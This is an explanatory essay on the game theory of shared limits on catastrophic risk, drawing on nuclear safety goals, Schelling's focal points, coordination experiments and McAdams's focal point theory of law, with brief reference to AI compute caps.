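# Arbitrary numerical limits and focal points in coordinating on catastrophic risk

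## What is a shared risk limit, and why is agreeing on one a coordination problem?

A risk limit is a stated level of risk, or of a measurable proxy for it, that an operator must not exceed. A limit is shared when several companies or states hold themselves to the same one. Nuclear regulators and aviation authorities have long used such limits, and people now debate whether developers of advanced AI should do the same. Much of the theory comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

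Suppose two companies each run a reactor, and both would accept a common limit on the yearly chance of a serious accident. Company A proposes 1 in 10,000. Company B, whose plant is newer, proposes 1 in 100,000. Neither can show that the other's number is wrong. Some people conclude from cases like this that coordination will fail, because no probability stands out as the obvious choice.

Regulators have adopted both of these numbers. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports that Hungary limits accidents that damage the reactor core to 1 in 10,000 a year for each existing reactor and 1 in 100,000 for each new one. The Dutch limit is 1 in a million for both existing and new reactors. Whether these differences make coordination hopeless depends on what the operators stand to gain and lose.

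### The same two proposals in three different games

Suppose first that A and B want to choose the same number, so that they can share inspectors and defend a single figure to the public, but don't care which number it is. Each cell in the table gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better.

| | B adopts 1 in 10,000 | B adopts 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts 1 in 10,000** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
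| **A adopts 1 in 100,000** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria, meaning that no actor gains by switching alone. If both operators use 1 in 10,000 and only A switches, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Game theorists call this kind of situation pure coordination. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, illustrates it with the choice of which side of the road to drive on. Left is as good as right, as long as everyone picks the same side. The difficulty is that there are two equilibria and the payoffs favour neither. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often solve this problem by finding a focal point, the equilibrium they expect each other to choose because it stands out.

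A prefers the looser limit, though, because its older plant would need expensive work to meet the stricter one, while B prefers the stricter limit because it wants its newer plant to be an advantage. Each would still rather accept the other's preferred limit than have no common limit.

| | B adopts 1 in 10,000 | B adopts 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts 1 in 10,000** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts 1 in 100,000** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

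In this mixed-motive game, the operators want to avoid a clash but disagree about which equilibrium is best. The two matching cells are still equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each operator chooses at random, picking its own favourite two times in three. The operators then match only four times in nine, and each can expect a payoff of 2/3, less than the 1 an operator gets by giving in. McAdams points out that in a game with these payoffs, even the player who likes the result less gains if something steers both players to the same choice. A has a reason to accept B's number once A expects B to stick to it.

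Both games assume an operator who adopts a limit also keeps it. Now suppose the two operators have agreed on some number, and keeping to it requires costly safety work. An operator who quietly crosses the limit saves the whole cost, while much of the added danger falls on other people. The payoffs below are the ones the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses for the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to betray the other.

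| | B keeps to the limit | B crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A crosses it** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by crossing the limit whether B keeps to it (4 against 3) or crosses it (2 against 0). The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to cross, although both would prefer that both comply. Promising beforehand does not help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise. Having A move first while B watches does not help either, because B would still gain by crossing, and A, foreseeing this, crosses too.

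This last table does not depend on the number being arbitrary, so the same temptation would remain under an obvious, universally recognised limit. A stricter limit may even increase the temptation, since breaking it would save more.

### Natural, arbitrary and unreasoned limits

A natural limit sits at a visible difference in kind, such as that between none and some, and people can find it without being told. An arbitrary limit could have been set at a somewhat different value with equal justification. The survey by Gordon and colleagues has an example of each in the rules for changes to a nuclear plant. Hungary allows no increase in risk, which people could guess without reading the rules. The Czech Republic allows a change if, among other conditions, it adds less than 5 in a million to the yearly frequency of core damage, a figure nobody would guess over 4 or 6 in a million.

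Read literally, the natural rule forbids even a useful modification that adds a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident. The only natural limit on the overall probability of an accident is zero, which an operator can meet only by closing the plant. Anyone who wants the technology to run at some risk therefore has to choose a point on a continuous scale. Splitting the difference between A's and B's proposals doesn't settle the choice, because there are several ways to do it. Averaging the two probabilities gives about 1 in 18,000, averaging the denominators (10,000 and 100,000) gives 1 in 55,000, and taking the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten gives about 1 in 32,000.

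A limit can have a reason behind it even if its exact value is arbitrary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a safety goal for people living near a nuclear plant, which is a level of risk it aims for but does not enforce directly against each operator. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk of prompt death from all the other accidents they face. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, give the underlying principle that nuclear power should not add significantly to the risks society already bears. This principle rules out a limit of 50 percent, but it gives no reason to prefer 0.1 percent to 0.2 or 0.05 percent.

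### Choosing a number, expecting compliance, punishing breaches

Arguments about arbitrary limits often treat three questions as one: which number the parties choose, whether each expects the others to keep to it, and whether anything happens to those who don't. Answering one doesn't settle the others. For example, a treaty may name a number that no signatory expects the others to respect, while people may reliably keep to a customary limit that nobody negotiated and nobody enforces.

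Expectations alone can get operators to comply with a limit in a pure coordination game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where an operator who fully expects the others to comply still gains by cheating. In that case, as McAdams puts it, the payoffs themselves have to change. The usual way to change them is credible enforcement, which means that actors expect a breach to be detected and to have consequences severe enough to deter it.

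Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that problems of international cooperation generally involve bargaining followed by enforcement. There are nearly always many ways to write an agreement, and the parties disagree about which is best, so they must first bargain. In most cases they must then enforce the agreement against the temptation to cheat, though a few agreements, such as air traffic guidelines, may largely enforce themselves. Fearon therefore considers it misleading to classify each problem as a single game, as scholars of international relations did for years when they treated arms control as a prisoner's dilemma and radio or air traffic conventions as coordination. A shared limit on catastrophic risk seems to fit Fearon's general picture, in that choosing the limit is a mixed-motive game and enforcing it is a prisoner's dilemma.

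The two stages also affect each other. If the parties expect that no limit could be enforced, they have no reason to bargain seriously over the number. They may then fail to agree on one because they all expect enforcement to fail.

Enforcement that works brings a difficulty of its own. In Fearon's model two states hold out for rival deals until one gives way, and if neither gives way at once, the average delay is

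T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x − y is how much more each side gets from its favoured deal than from the other, c₁ and c₂ are what each loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which both discount the future. With a gap of 0.2, costs of 0.5 each and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the expected delay is about 1.1 years. Halving the discount rate doubles the delay. States that care more about the future find a deal easier to enforce, but they also gain more from holding out for the better one, since they will live with it for longer. As Fearon acknowledges, the model is simplified to allow only two possible deals, whereas states negotiating over a probability could settle on any value in between. Still, the model gives a reason to expect hard bargaining over a number even when any number would do.

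### What "1 in 100,000" measures

A and B need to use the same unit to disagree meaningfully. A frequency is the average number of events per unit of time or activity. If a plant loses its outside power supply 0.05 times a year, the average gap between losses is 20 years, but two losses could happen in one winter. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the average gap is 10,000 years, which Siu and colleagues call a theoretical concept. But analysts can still use the frequency to calculate the chance of an accident over a given period or to combine several events.

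Nuclear analysts usually state risk per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. Suppose A's proposal of 1 in 10,000 a year covers a site with ten reactors, while B's 1 in 100,000 is per reactor-year. If the risks add up, A and B have proposed the same limit. Aviation analysts often state risk per flight-hour instead, and their figures look smaller partly because an hour is short. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year with a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster in each hour has a risk of 3 in 10,000 a year.

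Nobody can check numbers this small by counting accidents as they happen. Siu and colleagues report that US power reactors of the common light-water type had one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years. From that record alone, the plausible range for the true frequency runs from about 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is too wide to distinguish A's limit from B's.

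Engineers therefore use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents will occur from the chances of component failures and human errors. In the NRC's outline, analysts first name the outcome to prevent, such as damage to the fuel in the core. They list the events that could set it off and estimate how often each occurs. They then draw an event tree, a branching diagram of what follows as each safety system works or fails, and analyse each system with a second diagram, called a fault tree. Finally, they add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a damaged core. The total is the NRC's first measure of risk, the core damage frequency, which is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel.

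In an invented example, a plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year, its backup generators then fail to start 1 time in 100, and the crew then fails to restore power in time 1 time in 50. The estimated frequency of this accident sequence is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Each failure is common enough for someone to have data on it, or at least an informed judgement, although the full accident may never have happened. The multiplication is valid only if the analyst has allowed for shared causes, such as a flood that disables every generator.

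The results are rough. In most of the 1980s studies that Siu and colleagues review, the high end of the range for a plant is at least about ten times the low end, and that range leaves out flaws in the models and accidents nobody thought of. A's and B's proposed limits also differ by a factor of ten. Siu and colleagues give an illustrative example of a plant whose core damage frequency probably lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. Its median estimate is 1 in 100,000, exactly B's limit. Its mean is 2.7 in 100,000, which meets A's limit but exceeds B's. A usable limit therefore has to specify both a number and which estimate to compare with it. NRC guidance uses the mean.

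### How small risks add up

Either proposed limit sounds tiny for one plant in one year, but the chance of an accident grows with the number of units and years. If N units run for T years, each with a yearly accident probability p, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − p)^(N×T), assuming the risks are independent and constant.

| Operation | At 1 in 10,000 a year | At 1 in 100,000 a year |
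|---|---|---|
| 1 unit for 1 year | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 100 units for 1 year | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 units for 10 years | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100 units for 40 years | 33% | 3.9% |
| 400 units for 40 years | 80% | 15% |

Siu and colleagues do the same calculation for the US fleet. Using the average estimate from studies current at the time, they put the probability of a core damage accident somewhere in the country at about 0.005 a year, or 0.05 over ten years if the plants don't change. Studies from the mid-1990s implied twice those probabilities. The estimates fell partly because plants became safer and partly because modelling improved, so the risk itself fell by less than the estimates did.

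A limit on each unit does not cap the total. If the number of reactors doubles, so does the expected number of accidents, even if every operator complies. The total also depends heavily on the worst performer. Ninety-nine reactors, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident per year, together contribute just under 1 expected accident per 1,000 years. A single reactor with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year contributes slightly more than all of them combined, and its operator keeps all the money saved on safety.

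## Does coordination need a natural focal point?

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), starts from a couple who lose each other in a department store without having arranged where to meet. Neither can simply predict where the other will go, because that depends on where the other expects them to go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

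Schelling put coordination puzzles to an informal sample of people. When 42 of them had to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 said heads. Most of those who had to meet a stranger in New York City chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling thought they might have chosen the station because they came from New Haven, Connecticut. An answer also has to be unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

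Open-ended numbers were harder to coordinate on. Of 41 people who could name any sum of money, 38 named a power of ten, but only 12 gave the most popular answer, $1,000,000. Two people picked at random from this group would both have said $1,000,000 about 8 percent of the time. Powers of ten narrow the choice but don't settle it, and A and B are in roughly the same position with 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

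People who solve these puzzles do more than say the first thing that comes to mind. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested this in an experiment that the American Economic Association (2017) describes in *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* Participants who only had to name a year or an English city often gave their birth year or home town. Those who earned money by matching an anonymous partner mostly answered 1990, then the current year, and London. In the terms that came out of this work, an option has primary salience if many people pick it with no partner in mind, and secondary salience for players who choose it because they expect others to pick it that way.

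### Why limits in war fall at differences of kind

Schelling's larger subject was war, in which enemies may share an interest in restraint but can hardly negotiate it. In Europe, the armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other. A rule that allowed some gas could have taken many forms, such as allowing it only against soldiers, only by the defending side, or only after a warning. Schelling grants that some of these rules might have been fairer, but unlike "no gas," they would have required each side to guess which rule the other had in mind.

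The other main example is the Korean War, which the United States fought without nuclear weapons. Schelling doubts that the two sides could have kept to a limit on the size of the bombs or the choice of targets instead. He makes the same point in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length. He asks why eleven nuclear weapons, or a hundred, would be unacceptable if ten were acceptable, and whether the next target wouldn't seem almost as compelling if one bridge were a legitimate target.

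As an argument with premises, this runs roughly as follows.

1. A limit on fighting holds only if each side expects the other to stop at the same place.
2. Enemies at war cannot bargain over details. They convey proposals by their actions, and a failed first attempt may ruin the chance of any limit at all. **This premise concerns tacit bargaining only**, meaning bargaining with little or no communication.
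3. Under those conditions, the two sides can find the same limit only if it stands out from the alternatives.
4. A point on a scale of degree does not stand out, because the points next to it are almost identical.
5. So a limit on fighting has to fall at a difference of kind, such as that between no gas and some gas.

Schelling likewise limits the conclusion to tacit agreements and agreements reached through partial or haphazard negotiation. With enough time and lawyers, according to a passage that Isegoria reproduces, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. Reactor operators and AI developers can write to each other, publish drafts and meet for years. Anyone who uses Schelling's argument to show that they cannot agree on a probability, or that only a total ban could hold, would need to explain why it applies to parties who can communicate this freely.

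Schelling makes a weaker claim about people who can talk to each other. Each negotiator would usually concede a little more rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so both need a position from which nobody expects a further retreat. A negotiator who has been demanding 60 percent can drop to 50 and defend stopping there by asking "If not here, where?", but dropping to 49 would suggest that more concessions will follow.

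This favours round and familiar numbers, though not only differences of kind. When governments were deciding how much each should contribute to UNRRA, the Allied relief agency of the 1940s, they considered a great variety of formulas and settled on 1 percent of gross national product. One percent differs from 0.9 percent only in degree. (It was also the figure the United States wanted, so bargaining power may have had as much to do with it as roundness.)

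A point on a continuous scale can stand out if people have already marked it, which weakens the premise about degree even in wartime. Latitude is continuous and a parallel is only a line on a map, but Schelling considers the thirty-eighth parallel a powerful focus for the stalemate in Korea because it was on everybody's map.

The "no gas" rule also needed more than simplicity to hold. The European powers had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, but Schelling thought that only the threat of retaliation in kind could enforce it. Because the rule was clear, each army knew what would bring retaliation, but an army that did not fear retaliation could have understood the rule and still broken it.

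### When the players want different answers

A and B are in a mixed-motive game, which is harder to solve than the couple's problem in the department store. Schelling expected focal points to work in such games too. In one test, matching on heads would pay player A $3 and player B $2, and matching on tails would pay the reverse. Sixteen of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs chose heads. Schelling counted this as a success, because players who all held out for their own $3 would never have matched.

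The players had modest success at coordinating. These figures imply that a random A and a random B would match 58 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for the people who played heads or tails with no conflict of interest and 50 percent for people tossing coins.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) examined the effect of conflict directly in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. Participants chose between Chicago's Sears Tower and the much less famous AT&T Building across the street, and each player in a pair would get $100 if their choices matched. Ninety percent of the 60 participants chose the Sears Tower, so two picked at random would match 82 percent of the time.

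In a second version, one player would get $100 and the other $101 if they met at the Sears Tower, and the reverse if they met at the AT&T Building. Only 60 percent of 99 participants chose the tower. If both roles chose it equally often, pairs would meet about 52 percent of the time, so a one-dollar difference removed nearly all the benefit of having a famous landmark. The tower was also much less popular in a third version, where the payoffs were $100 and $110.

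These prizes were imaginary, according to the instructions in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*, and people may treat imaginary money differently from real money. But the same team also paid people to match on X or Y, and Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) report similar results for that game in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*.

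Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, then asked whether people would rely more on the focal point when the prizes were bigger. Their 288 students each played once, choosing between slips of paper with the letters A and B. Where the table gives two amounts, each option paid the larger amount to a different player.

| Game | Prizes for matching | Chose X or A | Chance that two players match |
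|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| X or Y | $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| X or Y | $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| X or Y | $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |
| A or B | £0.50 each | 85% | 75% |
| A or B | £5 each | 83% | 72% |
| A or B | £15 each | 98% | 96% |
| A or B | £0.50 and £0.60 | 50% | 50% |
| A or B | £5 and £6 | 46% | 50% |
| A or B | £15 and £18 | 50% | 50% |

With equal prizes and a stake of £15, almost everyone chose A. The students did no better than chance when the prizes were unequal, whatever the stake.

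Parravano and Poulsen's experiment doesn't quite test whether rivals would accept an inconvenient limit on catastrophic risk because they all have so much to lose. It multiplied every prize by the same factor, so the disagreement grew from 10 pence to £3 along with the stake. In a real catastrophe, the shared loss might be far larger than the disagreement. The game with $5 and $5.10 is closer to that situation, since the players disagreed over ten cents and stood to lose at least five dollars. It produced the worst matching in the table. Still, these were strangers playing once for small sums, with no chance to talk or learn.

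### Two accounts of how the players reason

Crawford and colleagues try to explain why ten cents would do so much damage using level-k reasoning, a theory in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) set out the version that applies here in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*. A level-0 player, who may exist only in the other players' imaginations, acts on impulse. This player chooses the option with the larger prize for themselves with some probability p above one half, and follows the label only if the prizes are equal. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on.

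If the prizes are equal, a level-0 player leans towards X, a level-1 player therefore chooses X, and so does a level-2 player. If they are unequal, call a player's larger prize L and smaller prize S. A level-1 player expects the partner to go for the partner's own favourite with probability p. Giving in then earns p × S on average, while insisting earns (1 − p) × L. Giving in is better when

p > L / (L + S)

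For prizes of $5 and $5.10 the threshold is 0.505, and for $5 and $6 it is 0.545. Suppose p is 0.52. A level-1 player then yields when the prizes differ by ten cents but insists on the larger prize when they differ by a dollar. Two level-1 players therefore fail to coordinate in either game, because both yield in the first and both insist in the second. A level-1 player could coordinate with a level-2 player, who does the opposite, but neither knows which type their partner is.

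Isoni and colleagues report a similar pattern. At $5.10, the players who stood to gain from X chose it less often than their partners did. At $6 and $10, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more. Once the prizes differ, the label does not enter the calculation.

Team reasoning, a theory that Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, has players ask which rule would serve them best if they both followed it. "Choose X" is a good rule when the prizes are equal, and it's still a good rule at $5 and $5.10, because the prizes give the players no better way to single out one option. So the theory explains why labels work when the prizes are equal but, taken alone, wrongly predicts that they work nearly as well when the prizes differ slightly.

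People may switch between team reasoning and level-k reasoning. In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (2019), van Elten and Penczynski gave participants an incentive to explain their reasoning to others in their group. Team reasoning played an important part when the payoffs were equal. When they were unequal, participants used level-k reasoning and often failed to match.

If A and B both regard the limit as a joint problem, team reasoning predicts that the one with the older plant will accept an obvious number even though it favours the other. If each instead starts from what the other selfishly wants, level-k reasoning predicts that an obvious number won't help, and that they may both insist on their own number or both give way, depending on how much the difference costs them. The experiments suggest that people fall into this second way of reasoning very easily. But they mostly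 record first attempts between strangers, whereas operators who deal with each other for decades can try more than once.

### Stronger signals and competing ones

Rojo Arjona and colleagues found a benefit from making an obvious answer more obvious, which neither theory predicts in its standard form. Players had to choose the same slice of a pie that had one red slice and the rest white. The pies had 2, 3, 7 or 11 slices, and the red slice stood out more when there were more white ones. Each of the 210 participants saw only one type of pie. Players with the 11-slice pie chose red about 20 percent more than players with the 2-slice pie, even in games where one player would get 15 and the other 6.

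Even with the extra white slices, conflict made people less likely to choose red. The slices had no effect in most of the games whose options also differed in total payoff or in how unequal the payoffs were. A dispute over risk limits is probably more like those games, because a stricter limit changes the total cost as well as who bears it.

In a second experiment, 98 participants saw all four types of pie. They chose red more often than the first group in almost all the games, and about as often with 2 slices as with 11. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think that people who had thought of choosing red on a large pie applied the same idea to the small ones. If so, practice on easy cases can partly make up for a weak signal on harder ones.

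Extra information can weaken a focal point. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a tax of $25 without talking. Most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people in both roles proposed an equal split instead. Negotiators setting a risk limit will have far more data than this, and much of it will support a different number.

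Even people with no conflict of interest can fail to coordinate on the one option that differs in kind from the others. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, paid pairs of students $5 each for choosing the same item from a list of three. When the list paired the Chinese city of Tianjin with two obscure presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, 64 percent chose Tianjin. When the presidents were Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, only 22 percent chose Tianjin, and the rest split almost evenly between the presidents. With Shanghai in place of Tianjin, the answers were close to a three-way tie.

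The students could see which item was different. When Gneezy and Rottenstreich paid others to pick the odd one out, 80 percent picked Tianjin from the list with Lincoln and Washington, and 92 percent picked Shanghai. Fame seems to have distracted the players from an easy solution.

Risk limits may also lack a natural focal point. Zero is the one natural limit, but an operator can't adopt it and keep running. Regulators already use both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so neither is the single obvious choice.

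### What changes when the parties can talk

In nearly all of these experiments, the players couldn't communicate. Isoni and colleagues describe a study by Cooper and colleagues (1993) of a game in which matching paid one player 600 points and the other 200. Without communication, pairs reached the first player's favourite outcome 19 percent of the time. When that player could send a non-binding message beforehand, the figure rose to 96 percent.

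A natural focal point has a less clear-cut effect when both sides can respond to each other. The American Economic Association describes a 2014 experiment by Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui in which two players had 90 seconds to divide a set of valuable disks on a screen, and got nothing if they finished with claims to the same disk. The disks' positions had no bearing on the rules, but in one lopsided layout the player on the left earned 10 percent more on average over 72 matches. The focal point gave that player a modest advantage but didn't prevent disputes. In many pairs, both players claimed the most valuable disk until one backed down just before time ran out.

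A natural focal point is therefore close to necessary only when the parties cannot communicate and may not get a second attempt, as in Schelling's wars. Even then, a line of latitude already drawn on maps can serve as one. The fact that no probability stands out is a good reason to think that A and B would fail to find the same limit without communicating, but a much weaker reason to think that they couldn't negotiate one.

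A natural focal point is sufficient under even narrower conditions. It is enough only if both parties care little which answer they reach, no other answer also stands out, and neither would gain by crossing the limit afterwards. A and B already disagree about which number is better, and if safety work is expensive, each will also be tempted to cross whatever limit they choose.

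## How can an arbitrary number become the one everyone expects?

The forum post *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* gives a reason to doubt that people can rally around a number. (A Schelling point is a focal point, and AGI is artificial general intelligence.) Its example of a policy people can rally around is "Shut it all down", the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's demand that governments halt research on smarter-than-human AI. The slogan survives retelling because anyone who hears a garbled version can work out the original.

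A cap on the computing power for training a model, by contrast, is a proxy threshold, a limit on something measurable that stands in for the risk. It has what the post calls a free variable. Nobody can explain why the cap should be exactly this number of operations and not another. People who spread the policy can therefore adjust the number to suit themselves, and its supporters may end up backing different policies. A and B's dispute has the same free variable.

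The post grants that a cap can work once its figure has become a "Schelling number". It doesn't explain how that would happen, but there are several ways.

### How people settle on a number

Roundness narrows the choice, as it did in Schelling's money puzzle, but it can't decide between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The parties can settle that by explicit agreement, though the bargaining may take a while. Once they sign, the chosen number stands out from nearby ones because anyone can check that it is the one in the text. That is a reason to use 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 90,000, though it has nothing to do with safety.

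If the parties are deadlocked, an outsider can announce a number. In another of Schelling's puzzles, one person had lost $16 and another had found it. Each had to write down a share, and both would get nothing if they failed to agree. Just before they wrote, a respected mediator suggested $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder, and everyone accepted. Nothing made $11 better than $10 or $12. The puzzle was informal and the money imaginary, but as in a dispute over a risk limit, the players could have settled on many different amounts.

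McAdams cites more formal experiments in which the players had no conflict of interest. In one, a suggestion from the experimenters raised the rate of successful coordination from 40 to 98 percent. In another, letting one member of each group of four signal a choice to the rest raised the rate from 18 to 79 percent.

Law can work in the same way, according to McAdams, and it has some advantages over other announcements. People are more likely to hear about it and to know that others have heard, and it stands out from competing messages. Suppose a country needs a standard system of measurement, and people have heard countless endorsements of systems X, Y and Z. One more endorsement of X changes nothing unless it comes from an unusual source such as the state, which stands out even if nobody thinks its officials know more about measurement. If people then adopt X, the officials gain a reputation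 for predicting what people will do, which makes their next announcement more effective.

The white line down the middle of a road, an example McAdams takes from Schelling, especially resembles a risk limit. The width of a road is continuous, and the line could just as well have been a few centimetres to the left. Drivers still keep to their side of it because they expect oncoming drivers to do the same. But the line's position is arbitrary only within a range that both sides can accept. If the painters left one lane too narrow for a car, drivers would ignore the line.

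A number can also become focal simply because people have been using it. The philosopher David Lewis analysed such cases in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a pattern of behaviour is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it if the others do. The definition also requires that another pattern could have served the same purpose, so every convention is arbitrary on Lewis's account.

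Lewis also required common knowledge, which means that everyone believes something, believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. McAdams thinks people need only the first few of these beliefs and some reason to think the rest would hold, since nobody reasons through infinitely many steps.

Precedent makes a number hard to replace. McAdams concedes that if everyone already drives on the right, an unenforced proclamation to drive on the left would probably change nothing. Similarly, even if an operator shows that a different risk limit would be just as good, everyone may still expect the old one.

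### Why it can pay to obey a spinner

People find it harder to go along with an announcement when it makes one of them the loser. McAdams and Nadler (2003) studied this in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* with the Hawk/Dove game, in which each player either insists (Hawk) or gives way (Dove).

| | B gives way | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **A insists** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

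Each player does best by insisting while the other gives way, and both do worst if they both insist. Suppose B gives way with probability p. A then earns p on average by giving way and 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, by insisting. These are equal when p is one half. In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, each therefore gives way half the time, both insist in a quarter of their games, and each earns 0.5 on average.

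Now suppose both players watch someone spin a pointer that is equally likely to land on "A insists, B gives way" or on the reverse. Say it lands on the first. If A expects B to obey, A earns 2 by insisting and only 1 by giving way. If B expects A to obey, B earns 0 by giving way and −1 by insisting. So each player does best by obeying, as long as the other obeys. Over many spins, each player earns 2 half the time and 0 half the time, which averages 1. No arrangement could give both players a higher average, because the payoffs in each cell add up to at most 2.

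The game theorist Robert Aumann generalised this idea in the 1970s as correlated equilibrium. A random device recommends a move to each player, and no player gains by departing from the recommendation if the others follow theirs. The players don't need to think that the device is wise or that they have a duty to follow its recommendations.

A and B could use a coin in this way to choose between their two numbers in the mixed-motive game from the beginning. Each would get an average of 1.5, compared with 2/3 if they choose at random separately. Even the operator who loses the toss gets 1. The loser in Hawk/Dove gets 0, less than the 0.5 it could expect with no signal, so Hawk/Dove is a tougher test of whether people will obey the signal.

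Correlated equilibrium doesn't explain why players would obey the spinner. If both ignore it and choose at random, neither gains by starting to obey it alone. It is also an equilibrium for both to always do the opposite of what it shows. McAdams raises this problem about the economist Roger Myerson's work on mediators, which shows that nobody gains by disobeying a mediator whom the others obey, but not why anyone would expect the others to obey. McAdams's answer is that people find an option more noticeable when someone has pointed to it, and expect others to find it so too. Experiments can test this psychological claim.

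### How often people follow the signal

McAdams and Nadler recruited 103 students, eight of whom served as leaders and did not play. The others played about nine rounds of Hawk/Dove at a dollar a point, each time with a new anonymous partner. Some groups got no message, some watched a spinner, and some read a leader's recommendation on the blackboard. The experimenters chose some leaders by lot and others for high scores on a quiz about a recent election. They secretly told the leaders what to write, so that every group with a message got the same sequence of recommendations.

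The last column of the table is a calculation of how often both partners would follow the message if they chose independently.

| Source of the message | Players who chose the highlighted move | Pairs in which both would |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 26% |
| Spinner | 65% | 42% |
| Leader chosen by lot | 74% | 55% |
| Leader chosen by merit | 76% | 58% |

All three kinds of message had a statistically significant effect. The leader chosen by merit had a significantly larger effect than the spinner. The leader chosen by lot did not, but the two kinds of leader did not differ significantly from each other. Pointing to an outcome, without a leader, accounted for more than half of the largest effect. Messages to insist worked about as well as messages to give way.

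Afterwards, the students rated a partner's choice as fairer if it matched the message. They particularly disliked partners who insisted when the message favoured giving way. McAdams and Nadler suggest that people can come to feel obliged to do what others expect of them, even if the expectation came from a spinner.

These results are surprisingly good compared with the experiments in which a difference of ten cents wiped out the benefit of an obvious label. One possible reason is that the label always favoured the same player, whereas the spinner gave both an equal chance. An experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues (1992), which McAdams describes, supports this explanation. Pairs could coordinate on payoffs of 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 3 and 7. When an arbiter recommended the same unequal split in all six games, more than half of the players stuck with the equal one. When the arbiter alternated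 between the two unequal splits, everyone eventually followed the recommendations.

A fixed risk limit is like the recommendation that never changes. If A and B adopt 1 in 100,000, B has the advantage every year. They might get closer to taking turns by trading across several rules, so that B gets the limit it prefers while A gets more time to meet it.

### From spinners to laws

In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008), McAdams and Nadler replaced the spinner with legal rules. They asked 361 people to imagine a dispute with a stranger over a stolen cat that the stranger had bought in good faith. Each side had to insist or give in without knowing the other's choice, and neither the police nor the courts would intervene. Some participants learned that the law favoured the stranger.

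The experimenters varied what would happen if both sides insisted. In one version, a Hawk/Dove game, the cat went to a distant shelter that might put it down, an outcome valued at −$200 for each side. In the other, a prisoner's dilemma, it went to a responsible owner far away, an outcome valued at $50 for each side. Giving in to someone who insisted was worth $0 in both versions. A participant who expected the stranger to insist would therefore do better to give in if the alternative was the shelter, and to insist if it was the new owner.

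In a second experiment, 92 law students negotiated over a contract. The relevant law was only a default rule, so it applied if the parties left a point open, and they were free to replace it.

| Dispute | Kind of game | Insisted, no relevant law | Insisted, law favoured the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Hawk/Dove | 44% | 27% |
| Cat | Prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% |
| Contract | Mixed-motive, like A and B's | 72% | 42% |
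| Contract | Prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 78% |

The law made a significant difference in both games that called for coordination and in neither prisoner's dilemma, as McAdams's theory predicts. But the evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests. A direct test of whether the law mattered more in one kind of game than the other was significant for the contract dispute but not for the cat dispute (p = 0.12). The disputes were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by guessing wrong.

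In the cat study, the 97 people who said they had chosen what they thought was deserved hardly responded to the law. If each operator thinks its own risk limit is correct, not just convenient, an announcement may have little effect on either of them.

### When one side can better afford a clash

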